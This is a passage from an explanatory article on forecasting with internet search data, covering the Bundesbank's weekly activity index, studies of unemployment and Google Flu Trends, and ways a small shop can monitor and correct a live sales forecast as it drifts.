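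The estimates made at the time were less impressive. On 12 May 2020, the index implied that GDP had fallen 1.9% in the first quarter, and three days later the statistical office announced a fall of 2.2%. At the end of June, a month before the official release, the index implied a fall of 5.2% in the second quarter, about half the official figure of 10.1%.

In October 2023 the index implied growth of 0.3% for the quarter that had just ended, but the Bundesbank's economists, using all their information, thought the economy had probably shrunk. *Higher-frequency economic monitoring*, a Bundesbank speech from that month, cited this example of the index's weaknesses and described plans to replace the index with a weekly estimate of GDP.

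The bank has also changed the ingredients repeatedly. Pedestrian counts replaced cash withdrawals soon after the launch, and other changes followed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Consumer confidence and searches for "state support" added; growth measured over 13 weeks instead of 12 |
| January 2021 | New source for air pollution |
| May 2021 | Card payments added |
| November 2021 | Consumer confidence removed |
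| January 2023 | Pedestrian counts from 21 cities instead of 8 |

The early changes led to a marked downward revision of the index. Each change may have been sensible, but together they mean that today's series for 2020 differs from the one people saw then. "State support" is also a search term few people would have chosen before the pandemic.

The Bundesbank's *Weekly activity index for the German economy* now warns that the index gives more false signals and needs more revisions than established German indicators. On 25 August 2025 the bank stopped publishing regular commentary and the implied GDP growth rate, but it still calculates the index every week. The bank reports on the index as a whole, so these reports don't show whether searches and pedestrian counts made it better or worse.

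### Gains that come and go

Both systems produced some of their best forecasts in periods of rapid change but later had problems. The same pattern appears in Tuhkuri's study of US unemployment.

The gains reported earlier, 4.3% overall and 18% in the recession, imply that including searches slightly raised the error in the other months. The recession covers about 18 of the 82 months, and excluding it leaves an average error of roughly 3.9% without searches and 4.0% with them. For forecasts one month ahead, searches cut the error by 34% in the recession and, by the same calculation, raised it by about 6% in the other months.

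The model that included search data captured the first jump in unemployment, but its estimates were too low immediately afterwards. Tuhkuri suggests that searches for benefits reflect new job losses better than long-term unemployment. If so, the right coefficient on searches depends on the stage of the recession.

Coefficients can change sign, as in Smith's results described earlier. Refitting the model can capture a real change in behaviour, but if the original relationship was a coincidence, refitting will keep fitting the model to noise.

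### Keeping a live forecast on course

Suppose the running-shoe shop has added search volumes to its sales forecast and wants to keep using the forecast for years. The owner can guard against drift in several ways, each with a drawback.

The simplest way to adapt to such changes is to refit the model every week on a moving window. If the true search coefficient drops from 0.2 to 0.1 pairs per index point, a 52-week window will give an estimate of about 0.175 after 13 weeks and 0.15 after 26, assuming searches vary about as much as before. A 26-week window adjusts twice as fast, but estimating each coefficient adds about 4% to the squared error instead of 2%, and the data don't cover a full yearly cycle.

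Results can depend heavily on the length of the window. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found that adding Flu Trends to past flu levels reduced the MAE by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on that length. Tuhkuri's gains also changed when the window was 24 or 60 months. The owner should choose the length from earlier data, like any other setting.

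A faster method is to run two forecasts, one with searches and one without, and let their recent accuracy set the weights:

$$\hat y = w\,\hat y_s + (1-w)\,\hat y_b, \qquad w = \frac{1/m_s}{1/m_s + 1/m_b}$$

Here $\hat y_s$ is the forecast with searches, $\hat y_b$ is the benchmark, and $m_s$ and $m_b$ are their average squared errors over, say, the last 13 weeks. If $m_s$ is 100 and $m_b$ is 50, the forecast with searches gets a weight of one-third. If it predicts 48 pairs and the benchmark predicts 42, the combined forecast is 44.

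These weights partly reflect chance, because they are based on only 13 errors. They also favour the benchmark in quiet times, so a signal that helps only in a shock will have a low weight when the shock comes. The shop's lead time further delays changes in the weights. On the Monday when the owner orders for week 12, the latest error available is from a forecast made three weeks earlier.

If a forecast is persistently too high or too low, the owner can subtract its average recent error. After four forecasts that were too high by 6, 4, 5 and 5 pairs, the owner would lower the next one by 5. This would have helped Flu Trends a great deal. But if the forecast has no bias and its errors are independent, correcting it by the average of four errors raises the typical error by about 12%. Averaging 13 errors reduces that increase to about 4%.

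All of these methods need a record of every forecast as issued, next to the benchmark forecast for the same week. A common check is to divide the sum of recent errors by their average size. In the example, the errors add up to 20 and their average size is 5, so the result is 4. Errors that cancel out give a value near zero. The owner can set a limit, such as 4, and investigate when the value reaches it. Correlation is a poor way to detect a failing forecast, because it stayed high in the winter when Flu Trends' errors were largest.

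Monitoring produces false alarms. If a weekly check on each product goes off by chance 1% of the time, a shop with one product will get a false alarm about every two years. A retailer with 1,000 products will get about ten a week, and someone has to look at each of them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the false alarms but lets a real fault run for longer.

As a last safeguard, the owner could decide in advance to return to the benchmark, dropping the searches whenever they have made the forecasts worse over the past 26 weeks and restoring them after 13 weeks in which they would have helped. This rule might have limited the losses of 2012–13, when even corrected Flu Trends estimates were worse than none. The drawback is that the rule can be slow to restore searches when they become useful again. In the unemployment data, searches did slight harm for years after the recession, and a forecaster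 who dropped them then would not get them back until the next recession was well under way.

The shop can reduce that delay if it keeps running the search forecast in the background and checks it by hand when sales change suddenly. The Bundesbank similarly defended keeping tools like its index ready for future shocks in the 2023 speech. This means collecting and adjusting the data every week, even in years when hardly anyone needs the result.
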